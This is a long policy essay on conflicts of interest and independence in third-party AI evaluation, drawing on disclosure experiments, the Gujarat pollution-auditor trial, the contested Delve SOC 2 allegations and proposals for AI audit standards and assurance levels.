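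The late disclosure doesn't show that o3's score was wrong. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, wrote on LessWrong that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was legitimate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model independently.

Commenters pointed out that OpenAI could benefit from the problems without training on them, by using them to compare versions of a model during development. Suppose 20 equally good versions would each solve 22 percent of 300 problems on average. If their scores vary independently, the best of them will score about 26 percent by chance. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose o3 this way, but its access to the problems made this possible, and other developers didn't have the same access.

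Our World in Data, which publishes FrontierMath scores, now states beside them that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that its models are among those tested. This is more useful than an acknowledgement in a research paper because people see it when they look at the scores. But disclosing funding does not reveal errors in the benchmark itself. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch later found and corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems, which raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

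### Advisers exaggerate more after disclosure

Disclosure can also change what a conflicted adviser says. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The 147 participants, all students, played either advisers or estimators:

1. An adviser examined a jar closely and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.
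2. The estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value. More accurate guesses earned the estimator more money.
3. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high.
4. Half of the conflicted group's reports carried a note in large, bold type that disclosed how the adviser was paid.
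5. Advisers also gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy.

The jars contained $18.16 on average. The table gives the average results per jar.

| | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
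| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested values about $3.30 above their private estimates, while those with a disclosed conflict went about $7.10 above theirs. Disclosure made the estimators more skeptical, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. The average suggestion rose by $4, while the gap between the suggestion and the estimator's guess grew by only about $2.50.

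Cain gives two explanations for the advisers' behavior. One is strategic exaggeration: advisers inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it. The other is moral licensing: advisers feel freer to mislead people who have been warned. A company that sells output filters might similarly feel less need to mention the filters' weaknesses once it has stated its interest at the top of a report.

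The evidence that disclosure hurt the estimators is less clear. Everyone tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought guesses closer to the truth. This probably explains why estimators with conflicted advisers did about as well as those with honest ones when nobody disclosed the conflict. The fall in the estimators' pay after disclosure was also just short of statistical significance.

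Cain's dissertation also describes a follow-up in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses near the university. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand, and each pair worked together for all four houses. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it.

Sah later repeated a house-price experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure. As in the original, there was little or no evidence that disclosure made listeners discount the advice more, or that it made their estimates higher or less accurate. But when Sah combined the two studies, listeners were financially worse off with disclosure. The effect on advisers therefore seems fairly reliable, and the harm to listeners somewhat less so.

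### What listeners do with a disclosure

People find it hard to ignore a number, even when its source has an obvious motive. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings had no significant effect. A buyer who reads that a filter stops 99 percent of attacks may still be influenced by that number after learning that the seller ran the test.

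Disclosure can also make people more likely to follow advice they distrust. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh act as advisers or choosers. Each chooser picked one of two dice games with small prizes. Game A had better prizes, and 98 percent of people in an earlier test preferred it, but some advisers would get a prize only if the chooser picked game B.

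When these advisers kept their interest secret, 42 percent of choosers picked the worse game, compared with 76 percent when the advisers disclosed it. Advisers who disclosed recommended game B slightly more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and among choosers who received the same recommendation, disclosure still made picking the worse game more likely. Choosers trusted the advice less after disclosure but felt more pressure to help the adviser. Sah and colleagues compare this pressure to the discomfort of refusing a beggar face to face.

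*Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) describes how, after a disclosure, people worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation of dishonesty.

The pressure fell when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, and when the chooser could decide in private or change the decision later. Members of an AI standards committee who have met every month for two years may feel the same pressure. If one of them announces that her company sells the control under discussion, the others may find it awkward to vote against it in front of her. To reduce that pressure, the chair could circulate everyone's interests in writing and then hold a secret ballot. Someone reading a vendor's report alone should feel much less pressure.

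Disclosure sometimes changes very little. Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, studied 1,903 patients whose doctors had earned more than $20,000 each from industry in the past year. Some patients received a disclosure with their appointment reminder. Afterwards they knew more about their doctors' finances, but trusted the doctors just as much and kept their appointments just as often. Some might reasonably have decided that the payments didn't matter, but others probably had no way to judge.

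A disclosure can even make readers trust an adviser more, since a company that pays an adviser presumably thinks the adviser knows the subject. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, studied this possibility with short disclosures in blog posts, where everything else on the page also draws readers' attention. A vendor's article about AI safety is a similar setting, and a statement in it such as "We have secured 500 AI agents" both discloses a commercial interest and advertises the vendor.

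### When people can refuse the conflict

These experiments mostly gave advisers a conflict they couldn't avoid. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let them choose. Advisers knew how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled in, while the people they advised saw only nine dots. In the first experiment, every adviser earned more if the other person guessed too high. Disclosure backfired as before, and advice was 92 dots too high on average with disclosure and 29 without it.

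In the second experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for an accurate guess instead. When nobody would know their choice, 63 percent accepted the conflict, compared with only 33 percent when they had to disclose it. The share of people who guessed within ten dots of the correct number rose from 14 to 35 percent. Most advisers who refused the conflict gave ethical reasons.

A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, produced similar results. Without disclosure, 39 percent accepted the conflict, compared with 16 percent when disclosure was mandatory and 24 percent when voluntary. But the researchers told the other participants whenever an adviser chose not to disclose. Outside the laboratory, readers rarely notice a missing disclosure. Voluntary disclosure of AI interests would therefore probably work less well, unless everyone had to answer the same questions and readers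 could see which ones were left blank.

Disclosure is most useful in AI when a person or organisation can give up the interest without abandoning their main work. An audit firm can decline to advise the companies it audits, and a researcher can turn down shares. A developer that assesses its own model can't stop being the developer, so disclosure tells readers little they didn't already know.

The effect of disclosure also depends on professional norms. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that among research participants playing advisers, disclosure reduced bias where people thought an adviser should put clients first, as in medicine, but increased it where they expected self-interest, as in financial advice. Among real financial and medical professionals, disclosure typically reduced bias. Accountants who audit AI companies have professional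 rules that could help in the same way, but many AI evaluators come from research or software and don't yet share an established code.

Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. An AI evaluator who sincerely believes that a client's system is safe gives readers no such clue.

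Disclosure rules also need someone to enforce them. The University of St Andrews' *Conflicts of Interest* (2025), a summary of evidence from medicine, notes that breaches of disclosure policies have led to limited action. In American universities, officials review the financial interests that researchers disclose. Bruton and Sacco argue in *What's It To Me?* that this protects science less than people generally assume. The reviewers may have interests of their own, since a university can benefit from the same industry money. An AI standards body that depends on sponsors would face the same problem if it reviewed its sponsors' disclosures.

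### Bias in a field with disclosure rules

Medicine has much more experience with disclosure than AI does. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, found that studies of drugs and medical devices reached favorable conclusions more often when the manufacturer sponsored them.

A more recent study compared meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, with and without industry funding. According to Healio (2023), conclusions were favorable in 17 of the 21 with industry-funded authors (81 percent), 7 of the 9 that received industry funding themselves (78 percent), and 30 of the 63 with neither (48 percent). Alyson Haslam, one of the researchers, told Healio that the difference remained even though many of the meta-analyses had disclosed their funding. She took this as a sign that disclosure is not enough to reduce or eliminate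 bias.

Bias may not explain the whole gap. Companies may prefer to fund research on their most promising treatments, and the numbers are small. Disclosure could help readers without changing what authors write, if readers discounted the conclusions by the right amount. But the coin-jar experiment suggests that this is hard. Graham (2025), a review of policies on funding bias in medical research, calls for more attention to the conditions that create conflicts and for tests of remedies other than disclosure.

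### An interest doesn't refute an argument

Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan didn't make SB 1047 a bad bill. Its clauses would have had the same effects whoever helped draft them, and anyone could read them and object. It is a mistake to reject an argument because its author stands to gain, since people with an interest are often right.

An interest should lower trust when readers have to take the author's word for something. Readers of Desai's article can read the White House accord to check whether it defines who may assess a developer. But they can't examine the experiences behind her statement that Schellman has "seen firsthand" why independence matters, so they have to consider how an audit firm might choose and interpret those experiences.

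How far trust should fall depends on how often the author would make the same claim if it were false. Suppose a buyer thinks that half of the filters on the market are good enough. An independent tester recommends 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. After a recommendation, the chance that a filter is good rises from 50 to 90 percent:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

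Now suppose a conflicted tester recommends the same 90 percent of good filters, but also 60 percent of bad ones. Its recommendation raises the chance to only 60 percent:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

The second recommendation is still worth something, but the buyer rarely knows the 60 percent figure. A disclosure reveals that the tester has a reason to recommend bad filters, but not how often it does. Buyers therefore have to guess how much to discount the recommendation.

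If the tester publishes everything needed to repeat the test, the buyer can check the result instead of guessing whether the tester's interest affected it. The interest then matters mainly as a reason to check, and especially as a guide to which claims to check first, since nobody has time to repeat every test.

Checking each claim isn't always enough, because an author can mislead readers by leaving things out. A filter company could accurately list ten attacks that its product stops, but readers would also need to know how many attacks the company tried. An author's interest is a good reason to look for missing evidence, even when every claim is true.

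Claims that go against an author's interest deserve more credit. When Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that Epoch couldn't yet vouch for o3's score, he cast doubt on a result that OpenAI, Epoch's funder, had just advertised. His statement is more believable than the same caution would have been from an OpenAI competitor.

Readers can also be too suspicious. Sah and Feiler (2020) examine how disclosure affects trust when the advice is good, and call the loss of trust a "disclosure penalty". If readers dismiss every vendor that reports its revenue honestly, vendors will report as little as possible.

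### What a useful disclosure contains

Many disclosures are too vague to help anyone. Cain quotes one in which the brokerage Charles Schwab warned that it and its employees "may have" positions in the securities it discussed. That warning could appear on every report, so it doesn't help readers identify the conflicted ones.

A better disclosure states the amounts that AVERI's left out and the specific business relationship missing from the note on Desai's article. It also covers access and control, which Epoch revealed late. It should appear before the findings, and contributors should see it before they agree to take part.

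The following example is fictional. Northgate Security sells output filters for AI agents. It has tested six filters, including its own, and recommends that a new standard require one.

| Question | Northgate's answer |
|---|---|
| What roles does the company have? | Northgate sells filters and tests customers' agents. The report's lead author owns 0.4 percent of the company and sits on the committee that is drafting the standard. |
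| How much money is at stake? | Filters bring in 62 percent of Northgate's annual revenue of $12 million. It expects a filter requirement to add about $3 million a year. The customer that supplied the agent for the test paid Northgate $480,000 last year, or 4 percent of its revenue. |
| Who chose the criteria? | Northgate's staff chose the 1,200 attacks and set a pass mark of 90 percent before the test. They paid a university laboratory $40,000 to review the attacks. The laboratory asked for 150 changes. Northgate made 110 and lists the other 40 in an appendix. |
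| What did the company exclude? | Northgate didn't test spending limits or human approval, which might prevent the same losses without a filter. It also removed 84 attacks that had crashed its own filter. If it had counted them as misses, its score would have been 87 percent instead of 94. |
| Who could veto publication? | Northgate's chief executive could, but asked for no changes. The customer had 14 days to correct factual errors and couldn't block the report. The laboratory may publish its own comments without permission. |
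| What can outsiders check? | Any researcher, including a competitor's, can obtain the attacks and the full results for all six filters. |

The fourth answer discloses the most important fact, which is that Northgate's filter passed only because the company removed the attacks that had crashed it. A reader who knew only that Northgate sells filters would have missed this. The committee should still ask someone else to repeat the test, because Northgate also wrote the disclosure.

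## What makes an outside review independent?

Having someone else repeat a vendor's test helps only if the second tester can report a different result without suffering for it. The best evidence on how to arrange this comes from a two-year randomised trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

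### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gas, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

The scheme had safeguards that would look respectable in an AI standard. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But the plant chose and paid its auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

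The researchers took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they reported.
3. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20 percent of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
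4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. The table shows the results for dust from boiler chimneys. "Just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 percent of what the law allowed.

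| Share of dust readings just under the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the dust limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings.

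Some audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants in the new system, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants put less into the water. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator rarely threatened closure or cut off the power when a plant was slightly over. It usually did so when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed behavior where plants expected a serious penalty. An accurate AI audit might similarly achieve little if nothing happens to a developer that fails it.

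The trial tested the new system as a package because the sample was too small to test each part separately, so nobody knows how much random assignment would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on each other. A plant could still bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat checks, and even with checks, auditors could still win clients through a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned.

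The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, but the pay began at the same time for every plant in the new system, so another change at that time could have caused part of the jump. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised that someone might check their work there too.

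The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and that the cleaner air and water are worth $7,300. J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, says in its press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that the regulator later made random assignment and double-checking part of its rules. 3ie, which helped fund the study, dates the revised scheme to January 2015. But the trial lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that auditors and the people who check them might eventually collude.

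### Seven parts of independence

The auditors in Gujarat's old system were independent in the ordinary sense, since they were separate companies that the plants didn't own. But they weren't free to report bad news without losing business. At least seven separate questions matter in judging how much of that freedom an AI reviewer has and how useful it is. In each row of the table, a review of a fictional developer has one flaw and is otherwise sound.

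| Question | How the review can still fail |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | A public fund pays, but the developer picks the evaluator with the most generous reading of "adequate safeguards". |
| Who pays? | A regulator assigns the evaluator, but the developer pays the invoice after seeing the draft, and disputes the hours until the wording softens. |
| Who writes the criteria? | An honest evaluator correctly confirms that a model is below a danger threshold, which the developer set too high. |
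| What else does the reviewer sell? | The evaluator's consulting arm hopes to repair whatever the review finds. |
| What may the reviewer see? | The evaluator tests the public chatbot and never learns that employees use a version without filters. |
| Who may edit or block the report? | The evaluator finds a dangerous flaw, but its contract lets the developer hold back the report until after the launch. |
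| Who checks the reviewer? | The evaluator skips half the tests, and nobody repeats any of them. |

The trial changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked. In terms of the false-pass formula, assigning auditors and paying them centrally meant that a bad report no longer affected their future fees, while repeat checks raised the chance of exposure.

In Gujarat, the law already set the pollution limits, auditors could sample waste water where it left the plant, and their reports went to the regulator in a fixed format. AI reviewers often have none of these advantages, so random assignment alone could give a developer an honest auditor who applies the developer's own thresholds to whatever evidence the developer provides.

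It is easy to overlook who set the criteria for a review, because an outside expert can put their name to one that uses the company's own test. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Having a third party do only the grading solves half of that problem, because the company still writes the test.

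Independence also depends on who decides whether to have a review at all. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the leading developers use outside assessments "where appropriate" to complement their internal teams' work. Some discretion is sensible, because a full outside review of every small update would waste the time of scarce experts. But a developer that decides when a review is appropriate can skip the ones it expects to fail, and the reviews it commissions will then make its models look safer than they are.

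### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a start-up whose software prepares companies for security audits such as SOC 2, the framework that AIUC and the American Institute of CPAs are combining with AIUC-1. In March 2026, an anonymous group of Delve's clients accused it of arranging audits that were independent in name only.

In a normal SOC 2 audit, the company describes its systems, and an outside accounting firm designs the tests, examines the evidence and writes the conclusions. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that Delve wrote the conclusions and the audit firms merely signed them. The post relies mainly on leaked files, including 494 SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts, and makes these claims:

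- The same passage about the client's security appeared in 493 of the 494 reports.
- All 259 reports that tested security over several months contained identical tests and conclusions, down to a missing word in one sentence.
- Some drafts already contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had supplied a description of the company, a network diagram or a signature. In one draft, random letters stood where the company's name should have been.

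Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that similar reports are to be expected because many clients adopt the same controls, and that the templates come from the auditors. Delve also says that clients can bring their own auditor or choose one from its network. In a later statement, Delve wrote that it does not fake evidence or sign audit reports, and that independent, licensed firms issue the reports. It has also called the posts a mix of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context.

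Delve's explanation accounts for identical lists of controls better than for identical results. According to DeepDelver, all 259 of the longer reports stated that the client had made no significant changes to people, roles or responsibilities during the period. If each company independently had a 95 percent chance of making no such change, the chance that none of the 259 made one would be about one in 600,000. Even if each company's chance were 99 percent, the chance for all 259 would be about 7 percent.

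That is a good reason to doubt the sentence, but an auditor could have done real work and then signed a careless template. DeepDelver says the final reports matched the drafts apart from the signature. Its members are anonymous and were unhappy customers, so a neutral investigator would need to examine the auditors' working papers.

Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, asked it to leave in April 2026. Its chief executive cited a breakdown of trust, according to Hills, who described the allegations as still contested. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that a class action followed. Neither event proves that the allegations are true.

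If DeepDelver's allegations about Delve are true, they reveal a weakness in rules that cover only the auditor's relationship with its client. DeepDelver claims that more than 99 percent of Delve's clients had used one of two audit firms in the previous six months. Suppose a platform sends an audit firm 300 clients a year, each worth $2,000. If the firm fails one client, it risks losing $2,000, but if that annoys a platform that has promised its clients a quick pass, it risks losing all $600,000. The firm could be independent of every client and still depend heavily on the company that refers them. An AI auditor could be in the same position if a certification company, an insurer or a testing platform sends it most of its work.

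Clients may not object, because many need the certificate to close a sale. DeepDelver's members admit that their own company adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate because correcting them would have taken too long. The client's customers have the strongest interest in a proper audit, but they don't choose the auditor and often don't read the report. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that the companies that relied on flawed certificates may be the ones that face liability.

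SOC 2 has rules against most of what DeepDelver alleges, so it is more useful to ask who enforces them. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver argues that, whether or not every allegation is accurate, oversight has not kept pace with the market for fast, cheap reports. He wants the American Institute of CPAs to police the use of its logo. Gujarat's auditors also had strict rules, but the colleges' repeat measurements showed that the rules had achieved little.

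### How much an AI audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess a particular system. This is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as the starting point for all frontier AI.
- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess its risks as a whole. This is the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
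- At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take progressively less for granted. At the highest level, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

Suppose a developer states that only 12 employees can copy its most capable model. To provide a low level of assurance, an auditor might read the security policy and interview the person in charge. For a higher level, the auditor might search the access records for anyone else who can copy the model. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to establish that the records were complete and that no second copy of the model existed elsewhere.

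These levels measure how much an evaluator relied on the developer's word, which a statement of financial independence leaves out. An evaluator with no business ties to a developer may still have taken its word for nearly everything. If the report gives its level, readers can tell how much of the conclusion depends on the developer's claims.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest safeguards for most of the seven parts of independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and choose their own measures instead of confirming results on tests the company selected. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions, and their boards would receive the full report even if the public saw only a summary. An audit's findings would expire automatically when an assumption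 behind them no longer held.

Confidential information makes the rule on editing hard to apply. A developer has good reason to remove instructions for getting past its safeguards, but it could use the same power to remove an embarrassing result. One solution would be to let the developer propose cuts and the auditor decide which to make. The auditor could then state in the public summary how many cuts it made and whether any affected a conclusion.

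The paper calls for urgent exploration of ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the developer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first capital. This would make an evaluator less dependent on any one developer. But if the developers also controlled the grants, an evaluator that annoyed several of them could lose its income from the whole industry at once.

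The Gujarat trial doesn't settle whether such a pool would work, because the researchers raised the money and chose the auditors themselves. A closer model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American public companies. A compulsory fee on companies pays for most of its work, so a company that dislikes a decision can't withhold its share.

### Who sets the rules for auditors

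Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates those firms and can fine them. But the companies choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that Congress didn't adopt a proposal to make companies change auditors regularly, though three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported it.

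Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could discipline auditors, for example by withdrawing their accreditation. The government would have the final say on its standards.

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim and colleagues (2025) focus on who writes the rules for audits. They argue that publishing more auditing standards could do harm, because the standards would contradict each other and fall behind the technology. They propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit methods, as similar bodies do in fields such as accounting and aviation. The board's standards would cover the whole development process, not only the finished system.

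A permanent board could respond faster than a legislature when a test becomes too easy. Vendors would also want to influence it, because a single decision could create demand for one company's testing tool across the industry. The earlier cases of the boiler code and the plastic conduit suggest that the board should publish its interpretations, keep people with a stake in a product from answering questions about its competitors, and prevent any industry from packing a vote. The board would also need members who can tell when a proposed test is impractical, and most people with that knowledge will have worked for a developer or an evaluator.

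The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, has published minimum conditions for third-party evaluations, known as AEF-1. They cover the evaluator's independence, its access to the system and the transparency of its results.

Shared conditions can help an evaluator that is too weak to insist on them alone. A developer can avoid one evaluator's demand for the right to publish by hiring another, but if every credible evaluator makes that demand, the developer has to accept it or explain why no credible evaluator reviewed its model. Evaluators also benefit from better access and stronger contracts, so they are partly bargaining for themselves when they set these conditions. That self-interest is fairly harmless where the public needs the same things, but it would deserve more suspicion if the group began to decide which newcomers could call themselves evaluators.

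### The rules for certifiers

Companies that certify management systems already have detailed rules on impartiality. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for these certifiers, acknowledges that fees from clients are a potential threat to impartiality. It leaves that arrangement in place and tries to limit the damage:

- A certifier may not offer consultancy on management systems.
- Someone who has advised a client on its management system may not take part in auditing that client for two years.
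- The people who decide whether to grant a certificate can't be the ones who carried out the audit.
- A certifier may not suggest that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper if the client used a particular consultancy.
- The certifier must keep looking for new threats to its impartiality and show how it deals with them.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Much of it concerns what auditors must know about AI, since a certifier can be impartial and still fail to recognise a bad risk assessment.

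These rules deal well with self-review. AIUC's staff help clients close gaps in their controls before AIUC tests the agents. A certifier that gave clients the same help with a management system would probably break the ban on consultancy. AIUC-1 certifies agents, which this standard doesn't cover, but AIUC could voluntarily separate consultancy from certification.

The rules do much less about who chooses and pays the certifier. The client can still pick the certifier it expects to be easiest and leave after a bad report. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers and sometimes watch them at work, but a visit the client knows about is a weaker test than Gujarat's unannounced measurements. ISO/IEC 17021-1 would have prohibited few of the incentives that corrupted the old system in Gujarat.

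### Random checks when audits are rare

Gujarat had enough auditors for random assignment, since 42 firms worked on the plants in the trial in its first year and more volunteered for the new system than the researchers needed. Probably far fewer organisations can assess the most capable AI models. If only three are qualified, random assignment still prevents a developer from choosing its favourite, but each evaluator will meet the same developers repeatedly and can easily guess who will check its work.

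Dividing the review among several organisations would help. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and groups of auditors, so that no single organisation needs every skill. It is easier to find several teams that can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks than several that can also assess biological risks, physical security and the company's decision-making. The report would still need a clear division of responsibility, or each team might assume another had examined a weak point.

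Random checks are also less effective when there are few audits. If an auditor falsifies ten readings, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of being repeated, the chance that at least one is repeated is about 89 percent. If an AI auditor falsifies its only large audit of the year, and inspectors repeat one audit in five, the chance that the falsified audit is repeated is 20 percent. It would be better to repeat some randomly chosen tests from every audit, without telling the auditor in advance which ones.

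Repeat checks also work less well when there is no true answer to find. Two people measuring the dust from the same chimney should get similar results, but two reviewers may honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Paying the second reviewer to confirm the first could reward conformity. Paying for accuracy therefore suits counts and test results better than overall judgments.

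Planting known flaws could make it possible to check evaluators' accuracy when the real flaws are unknown. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical contract in which the employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a public body could hide ten known flaws in a test model and ask evaluators to find problems. Suppose a careful evaluator finds each flaw with 80 percent probability and a careless one with 40 percent. The careful evaluator has an 88 percent chance of finding at least seven, and the careless one about 5 percent. This test would distinguish the two far sooner than waiting for severe accidents, provided that the planted flaws resemble real ones and the evaluators can't tell they are being tested.

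Developers might also change their systems for a review. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. A developer could supply a more cautious version of its model or temporarily tighten its monitoring. Auditors can reduce this risk by taking samples from the system customers use and returning after launch.

### People who move between developers and evaluators

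Many people who can evaluate an advanced model learned to do so at a company that builds one. Their experience is valuable because they know which internal documents to ask for and which reassuring answers to distrust. But they may also own shares in that company, have friends on the team under review, or hope to return. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods both for people who leave AI companies to become reviewers and for reviewers who leave to join AI companies.

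A strict rule on former employees could exclude much of the field. Suppose 50 qualified people left five developers in the past two years, ten from each. Barring them from all auditing would exclude all 50, while barring them only from reviewing their former employer would exclude ten from any given review.

The narrower rule, which keeps evaluators from reviewing a former employer, works only if they also sell their shares. An evaluator with shares in one developer could profit from a harsh report on its rival. Selling shares in a private company can be difficult, so some evaluators may have to stay out of the field until they can sell.

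Future jobs are harder to deal with, because nobody can disclose an offer that hasn't arrived. A two-year ban on auditors joining companies they have audited would remove most of the temptation, but it would also discourage people from becoming auditors, especially if developers pay several times as much. Evaluation organisations could compensate staff for the restriction or apply it only to those who lead reviews and decide the report's conclusions. Developers should also have to report job offers they make to an auditor during a review.

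### Access on the developer's terms

An evaluator can have public funding, no shares and excellent staff, and still depend on the developer for access. Fathom points out that this access shapes the evaluator's entire method. An evaluator with only the public product can attack the model and count the failures, while one with training records and the model's internals may learn why the failures happen and whether the developer already knew about them.

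If the developer grants access voluntarily, the evaluator risks losing it after a critical report. A legal right to see certain records would help most, but a useful start would be for each report to state what the evaluator asked for, what it received, how long it waited and why the developer refused the rest. A developer might have a good reason to withhold one file, but if the list of refusals was long, readers would know that the conclusion was based on incomplete evidence.

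Developers have secrets to protect, and an evaluator that keeps copies of a model or detailed attack instructions creates another place they could be stolen from. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could inspect the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under strict confidentiality agreements. They also suggest that AI could summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly.

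If the developer's own model reads the records and writes the summary, the auditor has to trust the system they are meant to assess, or one closely related to it. The auditor could instead choose a different model, write its instructions and compare a random sample of summaries with the originals. Someone independent would still have to confirm that the model received all the records.

### Public evaluators

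A government evaluator doesn't depend on the company it judges for its next contract. It can also use secret information about weapons or foreign attackers that a private firm may never see. These advantages make public bodies especially useful for severe risks, where victims are unlikely to have chosen the product and no customer pays to protect them.

Governments still seem to want private evaluators too. Nine countries and the European Union work together in a network of public AI evaluators. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to the trusted adoption of advanced AI. One practical reason is that public institutes can't examine every system a hospital or bank might buy.

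The institutes also have to ration their work. According to UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, its French counterpart advises evaluators with limited time, computing power, access and expertise to first work out which decision an evaluation would inform. This is sensible, but it means a public evaluator may examine a model thoroughly for one danger and hardly at all for another. A developer that advertises its government test should therefore say what the test covered.

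Secrecy limits what outsiders can check. UK AISI's summary also describes an article in which Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold details such as test questions about biological weapons and successful ways around a model's safeguards. Without those details, outsiders can't repeat the most important tests and must trust the institute. A partner institute in another country could repeat a sample of the tests and publish whether it got the same results, without revealing the questions.

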